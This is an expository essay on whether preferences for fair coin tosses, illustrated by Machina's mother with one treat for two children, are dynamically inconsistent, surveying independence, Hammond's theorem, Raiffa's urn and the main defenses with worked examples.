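# Fair coins and second thoughts: defenses of non-separable preferences against the charge of dynamic inconsistency

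## The parent, the coin and the losing child's objection

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her choices will lead to. According to expected utility theory, the standard account, a rational agent assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome, averages these numbers for each option, weighted by probability, and takes the option with the highest average. She can consider each way things might turn out separately, so when she decides what to do if it rains, she need not ask what she would have had if it had stayed dry.

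A person who wants two claimants to have an equal chance at a prize cares about something that no single result of the draw contains, since one claimant always gets the prize and the other gets nothing. Her preferences are non-separable, which means that the value she puts on what happens in one branch of events depends on what would have happened in the others. Critics accuse people with such preferences of dynamic inconsistency, because they make a plan and then abandon it when the time comes to carry it out, even though they have learned nothing that the plan had not already allowed for. Economists and philosophers have argued over this charge for decades, and one of their stock examples is a mother with a single treat to give.

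### The treat and the coin

Mark Machina gave roughly this example in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which of them gets it, and she would much rather give it to one of them than let it go to waste. But she prefers tossing a fair coin for it to giving it to either child outright. She tosses, and Abigail wins. Benjamin then reminds his mother that she preferred tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat. She is now about to give it to Abigail, so by her own preference, he argues, she ought to toss again.

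Ordinary children also object to coin tosses, but on other grounds. A parent's blog post, *Buy-in Before Randomization* (2022), describes two children who both want to be second to have their hair washed. They agree that a toss is fair, but afterward the loser raises new considerations, such as having the longer hair. Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, remark that every parent of two or more children can supply such anecdotes. In these anecdotes, the child turns against a procedure that had seemed fair. Benjamin's position is stronger because he has wanted the treat all along, brings up no new facts, and accuses only his mother of changing her mind. Machina thought he had a good answer to Benjamin's objection.

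The parent example descends from one that the economist Peter Diamond published in 1967, which Epstein and Segal (1992) describe in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*. A government has one unit of an indivisible good and a society of two identical individuals. It can give the good to the first individual or randomize so that each has an even chance. If the government gives their interests equal weight, it is indifferent about who ends up with the good, but many people would call the random policy strictly better because it gives both a fair chance. Diamond aimed the example at John Harsanyi's argument that a rational society must rank policies by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Diamond's example ends with the draw. Machina added a loser who objects while the allocator still has the good, which changes the problem from one about fairness to one about carrying out plans.

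Economists took up the example of the mother. Grant (1995) refers to her in the subtitle of *Subjective Probability Without Monotonicity*, "How Machina's Mom May Also be Probabilistically Sophisticated". A person is probabilistically sophisticated if their choices among uncertain prospects fit a single assignment of probabilities to events. So the mother's preference for the coin need not come from confusion about the probability of heads.

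### How the coin breaks the independence axiom

A lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. A sure outcome, such as "Abigail gets the treat", is a lottery that gives that outcome probability 1. A mixture of two lotteries is the lottery that results from using a chance device to choose between them. The mother's fair coin is therefore an even mixture of "Abigail gets the treat" and "Benjamin gets the treat".

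Under the independence axiom, for any lotteries A, B and C, A is at least as good as B if and only if mixing A with C is at least as good as mixing B with C in the same proportion. In *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Lotito cites the economist Paul Samuelson's explanation that combining each of two prizes with the same third prize should have no "contaminating" effect on the order of the original two.

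We do not expect preferences over ordinary goods to satisfy this axiom. Epstein and Segal imagine someone who is indifferent between a bottle of red wine and a steak. She has no reason to be indifferent between two thirds of the wine with a third of the steak and a third of the wine with two thirds of the steak, because she consumes both parts and they affect each other. Heads and tails, however, never happen together. If the coin lands heads, she does not also receive what tails would have brought, so the two outcomes cannot affect each other in that way. This argument from mutual exclusivity is the main source of the axiom's appeal, and a person who cares about chances will want to dispute it.

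Let A be the outcome in which Abigail gets the treat and B the outcome in which Benjamin gets it. The mother is indifferent between A and B, so by independence she should remain indifferent when each is mixed half and half with A. Mixing A with A gives A again, and mixing B with A gives the fair coin. She should therefore be indifferent between giving the treat to Abigail and tossing for it. She strictly prefers to toss, so she violates the axiom.

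Even if the mother is not indifferent between the children, she cannot rank the coin strictly above both outright gifts and still satisfy independence. If she finds A at least as good as B, mixing both equally with A makes A at least as good as the coin. If she prefers B, mixing both with B instead makes B at least as good as the coin.

In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson, who defend preferences like the mother's, point out that she also violates a weaker principle. They call it State Dominance, and it holds that two options are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes in every state of the world. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, one child has the treat under both the toss and an outright gift, and the mother does not mind which child it is. State Dominance therefore requires her to be indifferent between tossing and giving. This argument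 needs no premise about mixtures.

### A rule that prefers the coin

The argument is easier to follow with a definite rule that produces the mother's preferences. A geometric evaluator is an agent that works out each party's expected utility under a lottery and then takes the geometric mean of those expected utilities. For n parties its score for a lottery L is

G(L) = (E_L[u₁])^w₁ × (E_L[u₂])^w₂ × … × (E_L[uₙ])^wₙ

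where E_L[uᵢ] is the expected utility of party i under L, and the weights w₁ to wₙ are positive and add up to 1. With two children and equal weights, the score is the square root of the product of their expected utilities.

Suppose each child has utility 1 with the treat and 0.2 without it. For each of the mother's options, the average of the two children's expected utilities and the geometric score are as follows.

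| Option | Abigail's expected utility | Benjamin's expected utility | Geometric mean | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Abigail | 1 | 0.2 | 0.447 | 0.6 |
| Give it to Benjamin | 0.2 | 1 | 0.447 | 0.6 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Give it to nobody | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An outright gift scores √(1 × 0.2) = √0.2, or about 0.447, and the coin scores √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.6. Giving the treat to nobody comes last at 0.2, as it should for a mother who hates waste. The child without the treat has 0.2 rather than zero because, with zero, an outright gift would also score zero and tie with throwing the treat away. An agent who ranks by the plain average is indifferent between the coin and an outright gift, in line with independence.

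Biased coins score in between. If Abigail's chance of winning is p, the geometric score simplifies to √(0.2 + 0.64 × p(1 − p)), which is highest at p = ½ and falls evenly on both sides. A coin that gives Abigail one chance in four scores about 0.566, the same as one that gives her three in four. Epstein and Segal make this kind of symmetry an axiom. They add a strict preference for randomizing whenever society is indifferent between two lotteries but some of its members are not. Together with standard conditions, these two axioms lead to a quadratic formula instead of the geometric one, so the mother's preference does not depend on the square root.

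The preference for the coin does depend on the order of the calculation. The geometric evaluator first averages over heads and tails for each child, and only then compares the children. If the order is reversed, the preference disappears. Heads and tails each score 0.447, so their average is also 0.447, the same as an outright gift. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018), in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, make the same point for any function W that favours balanced pairs of utilities over lopsided ones. An agent who applies W to the two parties' expected utilities, and so considers how the chances are shared before the result is known, can strictly prefer to split the chances, and always does when the parties' positions are symmetric. An agent who applies W to each final result and then takes the expectation never strictly prefers to split them.

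### The loser's argument, step by step

A decision tree is a diagram of choices spread over time. Squares mark the points where the agent chooses, circles mark the points where chance determines what happens next, and a plan specifies what she will do at every square she might reach. The mother's tree starts at a square, where she can give the treat to Abigail, give it to Benjamin or toss a coin. The toss leads to a circle, and both branches from the circle lead to another square, because she still has the treat after the coin lands. Her plan is to toss the coin and then give the treat to the winner. Benjamin raises his objection at the square that follows Abigail's win.

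1. Before the toss, the mother ranked tossing a fair coin (0.6) above giving the treat to Abigail (0.447).
2. The coin has landed and Abigail has won. The mother can still give the treat to Abigail, and she can still toss.
3. If she gives it to Abigail, Abigail will have utility 1 and Benjamin 0.2. If she tosses, each child has an expected utility of 0.6. These are the figures she started with.
4. The options are the same and so are her preferences. She should toss again.
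5. If Benjamin loses the new toss, he can repeat steps 1 to 4. If he wins, Abigail can repeat them with the names exchanged.

Benjamin asks his mother to apply her own ranking a second time, so his argument needs no premise about what fairness requires. He does assume, without saying so, that the first toss has no bearing on how she should rank the options that remain. Andreoni and colleagues derive the same behaviour from their own model under that assumption. Their chooser splits the chances evenly before a draw, learns that some of them are worthless, then maximizes W again over the remaining chances and splits those evenly too.

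If the mother gives in to Benjamin, she ends up with a lower score, judged from the start, even though her ranking favours each extra toss at the moment she grants it. Suppose she grants him one extra toss, and that Abigail would not have asked for one had she lost. Benjamin now gets the treat if he wins either the first toss or the second, a chance of three in four. This is the biased coin from above, which scores 0.566, whereas a single fair toss scores 0.6. If she gives in every time and only Benjamin ever asks, he is certain to win eventually, and the score falls to 0.447. If both children have learned the argument, every loser calls for another toss, nobody ever gets the treat, and the mother ends up with 0.2, the worst result on her list.

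### If the objection is sound

Those losses explain why the objection has worried people who see nothing wrong with tossing coins for treats. Benjamin objects that the mother fails by her own standard, because she will abandon the plan she likes best and get something she considers worse. She could ignore a critic who simply said that fairness in the chances does not matter, since he would only be reporting a different taste. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) rejects the argument but calls reasoning like Benjamin's the most compelling case for separability that rests only on how well agents achieve their own ends.

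Lotito's review gives a general recipe for the objection. Wherever someone prefers A to B, but prefers B mixed with some third lottery to A mixed with it in the same proportion, one can build a decision tree in which she plans on B and then takes A when she reaches the choice. The objection therefore applies to every violation of independence that involves such a strict reversal, whether the motive is fairness, caution about risk or something else. If it succeeds, any rational agent must satisfy independence to avoid undoing her own plans, and a government that allocates a scarce good by lot for the sake of equal chances has the same problem as the mother. She could still toss a coin, but only as one way of picking a child when she does not mind which, with no reason to prefer it to giving Abigail the treat straight away.

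## How the charge of dynamic inconsistency is built

Benjamin's argument depends on unstated assumptions about planning. Anyone who thinks the mother may abide by the coin toss has to reject one of them or show that they are compatible with her doing so. The usual version of the argument has three premises.

Benjamin says his mother is dynamically inconsistent. An agent is dynamically consistent if, at every later point in a decision tree, she carries out the plan she preferred at the start, unless she learns something she had not allowed for.

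Dynamic separability is the rule that a choice at a point in a decision tree depends only on what can still happen. An agent who follows it chooses at each point as she would if the tree began there. Economists call this rule consequentialism, which is not the moral theory of that name.

Reduction means that an agent values a plan as much as the single lottery with the same final probabilities, so a half chance of a half chance at the treat is worth the same to her as a quarter chance. This premise usually comes with the assumption that a decision tree leads to the same result as its one-shot form, in which the agent picks one of the matching lotteries at the start and makes no later choices.

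Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, use a business example that helps distinguish the first two premises. A manager makes a production decision, learns whether the unit cost is high or low, and then decides how to market the product. Suppose the cost turns out to be high. She is dynamically consistent if she now follows the instructions for a high cost that she would have given an assistant before learning the cost. She satisfies dynamic separability if she does what she would have done had a low cost never been possible.

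### From the premises to the independence axiom

For any three lotteries A, B and C, we can draw a decision tree that begins with a chance node. With probability p the agent reaches a choice node, where she chooses between A and B, and otherwise she gets C.

1. By dynamic separability, she takes A at the square exactly when she would take A over B in a direct choice, since C can no longer happen.
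2. By dynamic consistency, she takes at the square what she planned to take. So at the start she prefers the plan of taking A exactly when she would take A over B in a direct choice.
3. By reduction, she ranks the two plans as she ranks two lotteries, the mixture of A with C and the mixture of B with C, each in the proportion p to 1 − p.

She therefore ranks the mixtures as she ranks A and B, whatever C and p are, as the independence axiom requires. Bradley and Stefánsson reason in the opposite direction. They describe a person who prefers f to g if some event happens, and also if it does not, but who prefers g as long as she does not know whether it happens. She plans to choose g, but once she learns whether the event happened, she chooses f either way.

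The mother comes close to this pattern if she has a slight favourite. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, remark that the dilemma looks even worse for someone who prefers the coin to either option but also prefers one option to the other. Suppose the geometric evaluator gives Abigail a weight of 0.55 and Benjamin a weight of 0.45. The fair coin still scores 0.6, while a gift to Abigail scores about 0.485 and a gift to Benjamin about 0.413. If the mother compares the two gifts afresh after the toss, she gives the treat to Abigail whoever wins. The toss could therefore never have got Benjamin the treat, so nobody has to ask for a second one.

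### Raiffa's urn

In 1968, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa published a version of the argument that concerns money rather than fairness. He started from four lotteries that the French economist Maurice Allais made famous.

| Lottery | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| a₃ | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| a₄ | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

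People typically choose a₁, the sure million, over a₂, and a₃ over a₄. No assignment of utilities can make both choices maximize expected utility. Moving from a₂ to a₁ means giving up a 0.10 chance of $5 million and a 0.01 chance of nothing for a 0.11 chance of $1 million. Moving from a₃ to a₄ is the same exchange, so an expected utility maximizer who prefers a₁ to a₂ must also prefer a₄ to a₃.

Lotito recounts how Raiffa put these lotteries into a tree. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. Drawing an orange ball pays a fixed consolation prize. Drawing a white ball lets the chooser pick between $1 million for sure and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. At 8:55 she announces which she will pick if she draws white. She draws one ball at 9:00 and, if it is white, chooses at 9:05. Since 0.11 × 10/11 is 0.10, her plans match the lotteries in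 the first table.

| An orange ball pays | Plan to take the million | Plan to take the gamble | Typical announcement at 8:55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | a₁ | a₂ | The million |
| Nothing | a₄ | a₃ | The gamble |

At 9:05, with a white ball in her hand, she has the same two options in both trees. Suppose that in a direct choice she prefers the sure million to the gamble. When orange balls pay $1 million, she announces the million and takes it. When orange balls pay nothing, she announces the gamble at 8:55 but takes the million at 9:05. She ends up with a₄, although she ranked a₃ above it at 8:55 and has since learned only that she drew a ball she had planned for. If she instead prefers the gamble in a direct choice, she reverses when orange balls pay $1 million, announcing the million and then taking the gamble. Either way, she reverses her plan in one of the two trees.

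Raiffa's argument depends on two questions. The first is whether the chooser's decision after a white ball should depend on what an orange ball would have paid. Someone who answers no accepts dynamic separability. The second is whether the choice she announces at 8:55 should differ from the one she makes at 9:05. Someone who answers no accepts dynamic consistency. When we multiply 0.11 by 10/11, we also tacitly assume reduction, which means that the chooser does not care whether she faces one draw or two.

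### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond, in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988), turned this line of argument into a theorem. He restates it in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992) with three axioms:

- The agent has some way of choosing in every possible finite decision tree.
- She behaves the same way at a square whether it lies inside a larger tree or begins a tree of its own. Hammond calls this consistency.
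- If two trees make the same lotteries available, she chooses the same lotteries in both, whatever the shape of the trees. Hammond calls this consequentialism.

An agent who satisfies all three has a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries, and the ranking obeys independence.

His terms can mislead, because he uses "consistency" for what other writers call separability, and "consequentialism" for the combination of reduction and dynamic consistency. He describes the consistency axiom as "almost tautological", since he argues that an agent at a square faces only what follows from it. Machina and other defenders of non-separable preferences deny this.

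The proof of independence follows the three steps above, using two trees that Gul and Lantto (1990) draw side by side in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*. One is the tree containing C, and the other is that tree's square alone. Under Hammond's consistency, the agent chooses the same thing at the square in both trees. Under his consequentialism, the larger tree leads to the same result as a direct choice between the two mixtures.

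The ranking itself comes from a similar construction. Suppose a tree offers some of the lotteries on a menu immediately and the rest only at a second square. By the third axiom, the agent ends up with the same lotteries as she would from the undivided menu. By the second, she chooses at the second square as if its options were all she had ever been offered. So if any of the best lotteries on the full menu lie at the second square, those are exactly the ones she would pick from that square's options alone. Choices that follow this rule for every menu fit a single ranking.

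Hammond adds a continuity axiom to get from independence to expected utility. The axiom rules out abrupt changes in behaviour as probabilities vary. Without it, an agent could satisfy the other axioms while caring first about the probability of the best outcome and using the probability of the second best only to break ties. No utility function could represent her preferences. Hammond then added assumptions about individual welfare and concluded that ethical decisions should maximize the expected sum of everyone's welfare. His theorem supports the kind of view that Diamond meant his coin example to refute.

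The theorem assumes that the agent satisfies the axioms in every decision tree, including trees she will never face. Sarin and Wakker impose dynamic consistency and separability only on the tree at hand, and they allow the agent to care about the order in which she learns things. Some preferences other than expected utility satisfy these weaker conditions. For example, an agent might have a set of probability distributions instead of a single one and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Sarin and Wakker show that she can work backward from the end of a tree, replacing each gamble with the sum of money she finds equally good, and still use the same kind of rule to evaluate whole plans at the start.

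### What any two of the premises allow

Karni and Schmeidler's *Atemporal dynamic consistency and expected utility theory* (1991) and Volij's *Dynamic Consistency, Consequentialism and The Reduction of Compound Lotteries* (1994) connect the independence axiom with the conditions in their titles. Dynamic consistency, separability and reduction together imply independence, but any two of them are compatible with preferences that violate it. Three people at Raiffa's urn can illustrate this. All three prefer a sure million to the gamble, and a₃ to a₄ as single lotteries. The orange balls pay nothing.

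Ann announces that she will take the gamble but then takes the million, so she is dynamically inconsistent, though she satisfies separability and reduction. Beth announces that she will take the gamble and does, because at 9:05 she still gives weight to the 0.89 chance of nothing that she has just avoided. She satisfies dynamic consistency and reduction but violates separability, since she would take the million if someone offered her the same choice outright.

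Carla works backward. She sees that with a white ball she would take the million, replaces that later choice with the million, and announces it at 8:55. She carries out her plan and ignores what an orange ball would have paid. However, she ranks the million above the gamble in the two-stage tree, even though she ranks a₃ above a₄ when the same final chances are presented as single lotteries. She therefore violates reduction. The economist Uzi Segal has supplied axioms for preferences like hers.

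### Why the published results range so widely

Dekel and colleagues list what economists had concluded by 1991 about which preferences dynamic consistency permits. Machina had found that it does not restrict preferences at all, Hammond had found that it permits only expected utility, and two other results fell in between. These conclusions do not contradict one another, because they rest on different assumptions about what a later choice may depend on and what counts as a failure of consistency.

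Machina does not have to restrict preferences because he gives up separability. If the chooser at a later decision node ranks each option by the whole original lottery it would complete, she can carry out her best plan whatever her preferences are. Hammond keeps separability and applies it in every tree, which leaves only expected utility preferences. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra assume that the chooser uses the same ranking before and after a risk resolves, and they also arrive at expected utility.

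*"Making book against oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory* (Green 1987) keeps separability but counts only some losses as failures. Green imagines a trader who knows a person's preferences. The trader can split a lottery into stages and, at each stage, offer to swap whatever she holds for something she likes at least as much. Green asks when the trader could lead her, through swaps she accepts, to a prospect that anyone who likes money would rank below the one she began with.

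Suppose she values each of two tickets at $45 but values a coin toss between them at $60, which is the mother's pattern with money in place of scores. She pays $60 for the toss. After the coin lands, the trader buys the ticket she won for $45. She agreed to every step, and she is $15 poorer whichever way the coin fell.

The trader can do this because she ranks a mixture above both of its parts. Preferences are quasi-convex if no mixture of two lotteries ranks above both of them. Green proves that a person who starts with a guaranteed sum is safe from the trader if and only if her preferences are quasi-convex. If they are, each time a chance event resolves, some branch is at least as good as what she held before. Following such branches to the end leads to an amount at least as large as her starting sum, and she has some chance of getting it. So the trader cannot be sure of a profit.

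Quasi-convexity no longer protects an agent whose starting wealth is itself risky. Someone who owns a₄ in the form of Raiffa's urn, and who prefers the sure million in a direct choice, pays a small fee to turn her claim on a white ball into the gamble, because she prefers a₃ to a₄. If she draws white, she pays a second fee to turn the gamble back into the million. She now has what she started with, less the fees. Green shows that a trader who can observe how her initial risk turns out can exploit any violation of independence in a similar way. He concludes that the argument strongly supports quasi-convexity but gives only qualified support to independence.

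Gul and Lantto assume that the agent's behaviour in trees always matches a single ranking of lotteries, and then require less than full separability. Suppose she reaches a later square where every option was already open to her at the start, including a lottery she ranked best then. Under their weaker rule, choosing that lottery must still be acceptable. They argue that she cannot be disappointed at such a square, because the best option is still there, and she cannot be elated, because nothing better has turned up.

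Gul and Lantto prove that this rule is equivalent to betweenness if the agent's ranking is continuous and she prefers better chances of more money. Betweenness means that someone who is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. They also arrive at betweenness through the example of a commuter with two equally good plans. She can drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, or take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. If driving in the rain and walking in the sun were worse than these plans, she could not decide what to do in the rain without first deciding what to do in the sun. A person who makes the typical Allais choices can satisfy betweenness, so Gul and Lantto's result allows many of the preferences that Hammond's rules out.

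It excludes the mother, who is indifferent between the two gifts but strictly prefers the coin to either. Green's condition also excludes her, because she ranks the coin, a mixture of the two gifts, above both. Her violation is substantial. By the geometric rule, a lottery that gives each child a 31 per cent chance of the treat, and leaves a 38 per cent chance that nobody gets it, is as good as an outright gift.

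Benjamin's argument therefore does not need full separability. After Abigail wins the toss, all his mother's options are ones she had before it, including the fair coin, which she ranked best. Gul and Lantto's weaker rule then implies that tossing again is acceptable, even though giving Benjamin an extra toss lowers her score, judged from the start.

In a footnote, Gul and Lantto say the mother resists their rule because of considerations of equity that arise when a prize is indivisible, and suggest that these may matter less to a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. That explains why her case did not trouble them, but the argument still applies to her. Their defense of the rule also considers only what the chooser herself might feel, whereas Abigail's claim to the treat once she has won does not depend on her mother's elation or disappointment.

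### Which premise each defense gives up

Since even the weakened premises rule out the mother's preferences, her defenders have to reject a premise or redescribe her case. They could reject dynamic consistency, but they would then have to agree with Benjamin that she will toss again and deny that anything is wrong with doing so. Few would choose this option, since Bradley and Stefánsson report that most decision theorists think a rational agent looks ahead to her later choices. A defense can also reject more than one premise. Bradley and Stefánsson's own defense argues that an agent who cares about how chances are shared may violate both separability and reduction.

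| Defense | What it gives up | How the mother then chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences that count what might have happened | Dynamic separability | She ranks her options by the whole lottery each would complete, including the chance Benjamin has already had |
| Outcomes described with their history | None of the premises, but it changes the list of outcomes | She treats a gift after a fair toss as a different outcome from a gift without one |
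| Resolute choice | Dynamic separability | She adopts the best plan and keeps to it, even if she would choose differently on meeting the options afresh |
| Sophisticated choice | The agreement between a tree and its one-shot form | She predicts what she will do after the toss and considers only plans she will carry out |
| Recursive preferences | Reduction | She evaluates the tree stage by stage and need not value it like a single lottery with the same final chances |
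| Evaluation of whole policies | Dynamic separability | She acts on the policy that was best before the toss, even though she now knows who won |

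## Preferences that count what might have happened

Machina replies that Benjamin's mother never agreed to ignore the first toss. Benjamin treats the decision after the toss as the start of a new decision tree. According to Lotito, Machina traces the whole charge of inconsistency to this way of reconsidering a choice partway through. Machina also objects that this approach assumes what the critics set out to prove. Dynamic separability extends independence to branches that chance has already ruled out. A person with non-separable preferences rejects independence, so a critic cannot fault her for violating dynamic separability without giving a further reason to accept it.

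Gul and Lantto quote Machina's remark that risk an agent has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", rather than irrelevant. Someone who ate steak at noon no longer has it, but having eaten it may make her want something else for dinner. Benjamin has likewise had his half chance of the treat, and his mother can take that chance into account although it is over.

Her preference for the coin alone does not settle the matter. Epstein (1992) points out in *Behavior under risk* that theories of this kind usually specify a single utility function for a single moment of choice. Strictly speaking, they therefore do not apply to choices spread over time, which would need a utility function for each moment. Benjamin fills this gap by applying his mother's original ranking to whatever can still happen, while Machina uses a different rule.

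### The rule as a formula

Let V be the number that an agent's original ranking assigns to each lottery. Suppose she reaches a square that she had probability p of reaching, and let C be the lottery she would have had otherwise. Machina's agent values each way of continuing, X, by

V(X, given what might have happened) = V(pX + (1 − p)C)

and chooses the X with the highest value. She keeps C fixed, since she can no longer affect it, but she does not drop it. Lotito regards her as essentially the same as the resolute chooser, who keeps to her plan because she has adopted it.

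For an expected utility maximizer, V(pX + (1 − p)C) equals pV(X) + (1 − p)V(C). The last term is the same for every X, so C doesn't affect her choice, and Machina's rule agrees with dynamic separability. C does affect the geometric evaluator's choice, because she multiplies the children's expected utilities, each of which includes a contribution from C.

### After Abigail wins

When the mother reaches the square after Abigail's win, p is ½ and C is "Benjamin gets the treat". The chances and expected utilities below cover the whole tree, including the branch in which Benjamin would have won.

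| What she does after Abigail wins | Abigail's overall chance | Benjamin's overall chance | Abigail's expected utility | Benjamin's expected utility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Abigail | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Toss again | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.566 |
| Give it to Benjamin | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.447 |
| Give it to nobody | 0 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.346 |

Giving Abigail the treat keeps the plan's value at 0.6, whereas tossing again lowers it to √(0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.566. A biased coin would also lower it, because the value keeps rising as Abigail's chance in the second toss goes from 0 to 1. A mother who refuses Benjamin a second toss is therefore maximizing the same V she maximized by tossing the first time.

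Benjamin is wrong that his mother has the same options as before. Before the toss, tossing a fair coin gave each child an even chance. Once Abigail has won, tossing again would mean an overall chance of one quarter for her and three quarters for him. Bradley and Stefánsson give these figures as their own reason against a second toss. They argue that a fair chance benefits both children however the coin lands, and that a mother who goes back on the result destroys that benefit. They also think it plausible, and compatible with their view, that Abigail owns the treat once she has won it, so Benjamin no longer has any claim to it.

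### The choice she never had to make

The table assumes that the mother would have given Benjamin the treat if he had won. Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, points out that this too would have been a choice of hers, and that chance never put her in a position to make it. Economists who follow Machina usually fix that choice by looking up what her best initial plan prescribed. Wakker calls this committed updating. In what he calls strategic updating, the agent instead pairs each option with the best choice she could have made in the other branch:

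V(X, given what might have happened) = the highest value of V(pX + (1 − p)C) over every C she could have chosen

Wakker argues for strategic updating with an example. A chooser has an even chance of reaching either of two squares, and at each she can take $40 or gamble on an even chance of $100. He scores her possible plans with formulas that psychologists have fitted to people's choices. Taking $40 at both squares scores 25.7, gambling at both scores 24.2, and gambling at only one scores 23.9. She therefore plans to take the $40, whichever square she reaches.

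Now suppose that the first square also offers an even chance of $112. Her best plan is now to take this new gamble at the first square and the $100 gamble at the second, which scores 26.0. If she treats the gamble at the second square as fixed, she ranks the $100 gamble above the $40 at the first, by 24.2 to 23.9. The new option has reversed her ranking of the two old ones. Under strategic updating, she ranks the $40 higher with or without the new option. Wakker also proves that an agent who always carries out her best initial plan maximizes the strategic formula at every square.

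Strategic updating seems at first to help Benjamin, because it makes every option except waste tie with giving the treat to the winner. After Abigail wins the toss, his mother could give him the treat and say that she would have given it to Abigail if he had won. Each child would then have had an even chance, and the score would be 0.6. Tossing again and saying that she would have done the same for Abigail also scores 0.6.

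Wakker replies that the mother announced before the toss that Abigail would get the treat on heads and Benjamin on tails. Her announcement commits her to what she would have done at the other square, so the committed formula applies and she ranks her options as in the table. A coin toss therefore needs a prior statement of what each side means. Without one, giving the treat to the loser would divide the chances just as evenly.

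This also explains why a person who cares about equal chances may not want to see the coin too early. Bradley and Stefánsson note that she will want to settle who gets the good on heads and who on tails before she learns how the coin landed. She doesn't object to knowing the result, but if she learns it first, she can no longer use the toss to divide the chances. Some critics treat such aversion to information as irrational. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that anyone who reasonably values equal chances will behave this way, so citing this behaviour against her begs the question.

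### A lost chance that makes a bad offer acceptable

Trautmann and Wakker apply Machina's reply to a person who has a stake in the result. In their random ultimatum game, a random draw picks one of two ways to divide a pie between a responder and a passive player, with equal probability. Both players receive their shares if the responder accepts the division, and nothing if she rejects it. She either commits to a decision on each division before the draw or decides after learning which one was drawn.

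In the extreme case, one division gives the responder the whole pie and the other gives it all to the passive player. If she draws the second, she gets nothing whatever she does, but by rejecting it she can stop the passive player from getting everything.

Suppose she values a division at her own share minus half the gap between the two shares. If she considers only the final division, which Trautmann and Wakker call outcome fairness, accepting is worth −0.5 and rejecting is worth 0, so she rejects. If she considers expected shares, which they call process fairness, accepting leaves each player with an expected half of the pie and is worth 0.5. Rejecting leaves her with an expected half and the other player with nothing, which is worth 0.25, so she accepts the bad division because she had a fair chance of the good one.

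| How she judges the bad division | Before the draw | After the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Process fairness | Accept (0.5 against 0.25) | Accept (0.5 against 0.25) |
| Outcome fairness | Reject (0.25 against 0) | Reject (0 against −0.5) |

A responder who follows the same row before and after the draw is dynamically consistent. Trautmann and Wakker use Machina's reply to justify following process fairness throughout. They expect many people to switch, judging by process before the draw and by outcome after it. Before the draw the responder considers the whole tree, but afterward she may consider only the unequal division in front of her. In 2010 they knew of no study that had looked for this switch directly.

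They suggest that organizations can prevent it. Several employees in a firm often want the same task, and the firm can use contracts to hold the losers to a fair allocation. The game is a mild test of the rule, however, because the responder loses no money by accepting, so it does not show whether a past chance would reconcile her to a real loss.

### How far back the history goes

Wakker objects that this approach is intractable because each decision depends on everything that might have happened to the agent but did not. According to Wakker, Machina accepts that a complete analysis would have to include all of this, but suggests that agents may ignore events from long ago whose influence has faded.

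The mother's choice can depend on where she starts her decision tree. Suppose that Benjamin won last week's treat in a fair toss, and that each child's utility adds up over the two weeks. If she starts the tree today, she tosses as before. If she counts last week's treat but not the toss that decided it, giving Abigail this week's treat brings both children to 1.2 and scores 1.2, while a toss scores √(0.8 × 1.6), or about 1.131, so she gives Abigail the treat.

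If she starts before last week's toss, she can compare a plan to toss every week with a plan to give the second treat to whoever lost the first toss. Both give each child an expected 1.2, so she is indifferent between them and now does whatever she had planned. Machina's formula does not help her choose among these starting points.

If she also counts risks from further back, she has less reason to toss the coin at all. Border and Segal (1994), in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences*, prove that an agent who is dynamically consistent in Machina's sense comes arbitrarily close to expected utility after a sufficiently unlikely event, provided that her preferences are differentiable (roughly, that V varies smoothly with the probabilities). Her remaining choices in an unlikely branch can change the whole lottery only slightly, and V is almost linear in the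 probabilities over such small changes, as it would be under expected utility.

Suppose the mother had one chance in a hundred of facing today's choice, and that in all other cases each child would have had an expected utility of 0.6. Tossing then scores 0.6, giving the treat to Abigail about 0.59999, and giving it to nobody 0.596. Without this history, the gap in score between tossing and giving the treat to Abigail was more than half as large as the gap between giving it to her and giving it to nobody. Now the first gap is about 300 times smaller than the second, and the trouble of finding a coin would outweigh her preference for tossing. Any detailed account of a person's life so far describes something very improbable, so a mother who counted her whole life this way would have almost no reason to toss.

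Her defenders therefore need a history that includes today's toss but leaves out most of what came before. Fairness suggests starting with this treat, because both children want it and she tossed the coin to decide between them. A person choosing among gambles for money has no similar reason to start her history at any particular point.

### Whether behaviour can refute the theory

If past risks count, an observer who sees only the mother's present options can explain almost anything she does. If she gives Abigail the treat outright, perhaps Abigail won a toss that the observer missed. Wakker raises the same possibility for an economist who sees the options at one decision node but doesn't know about the branch that chance ruled out.

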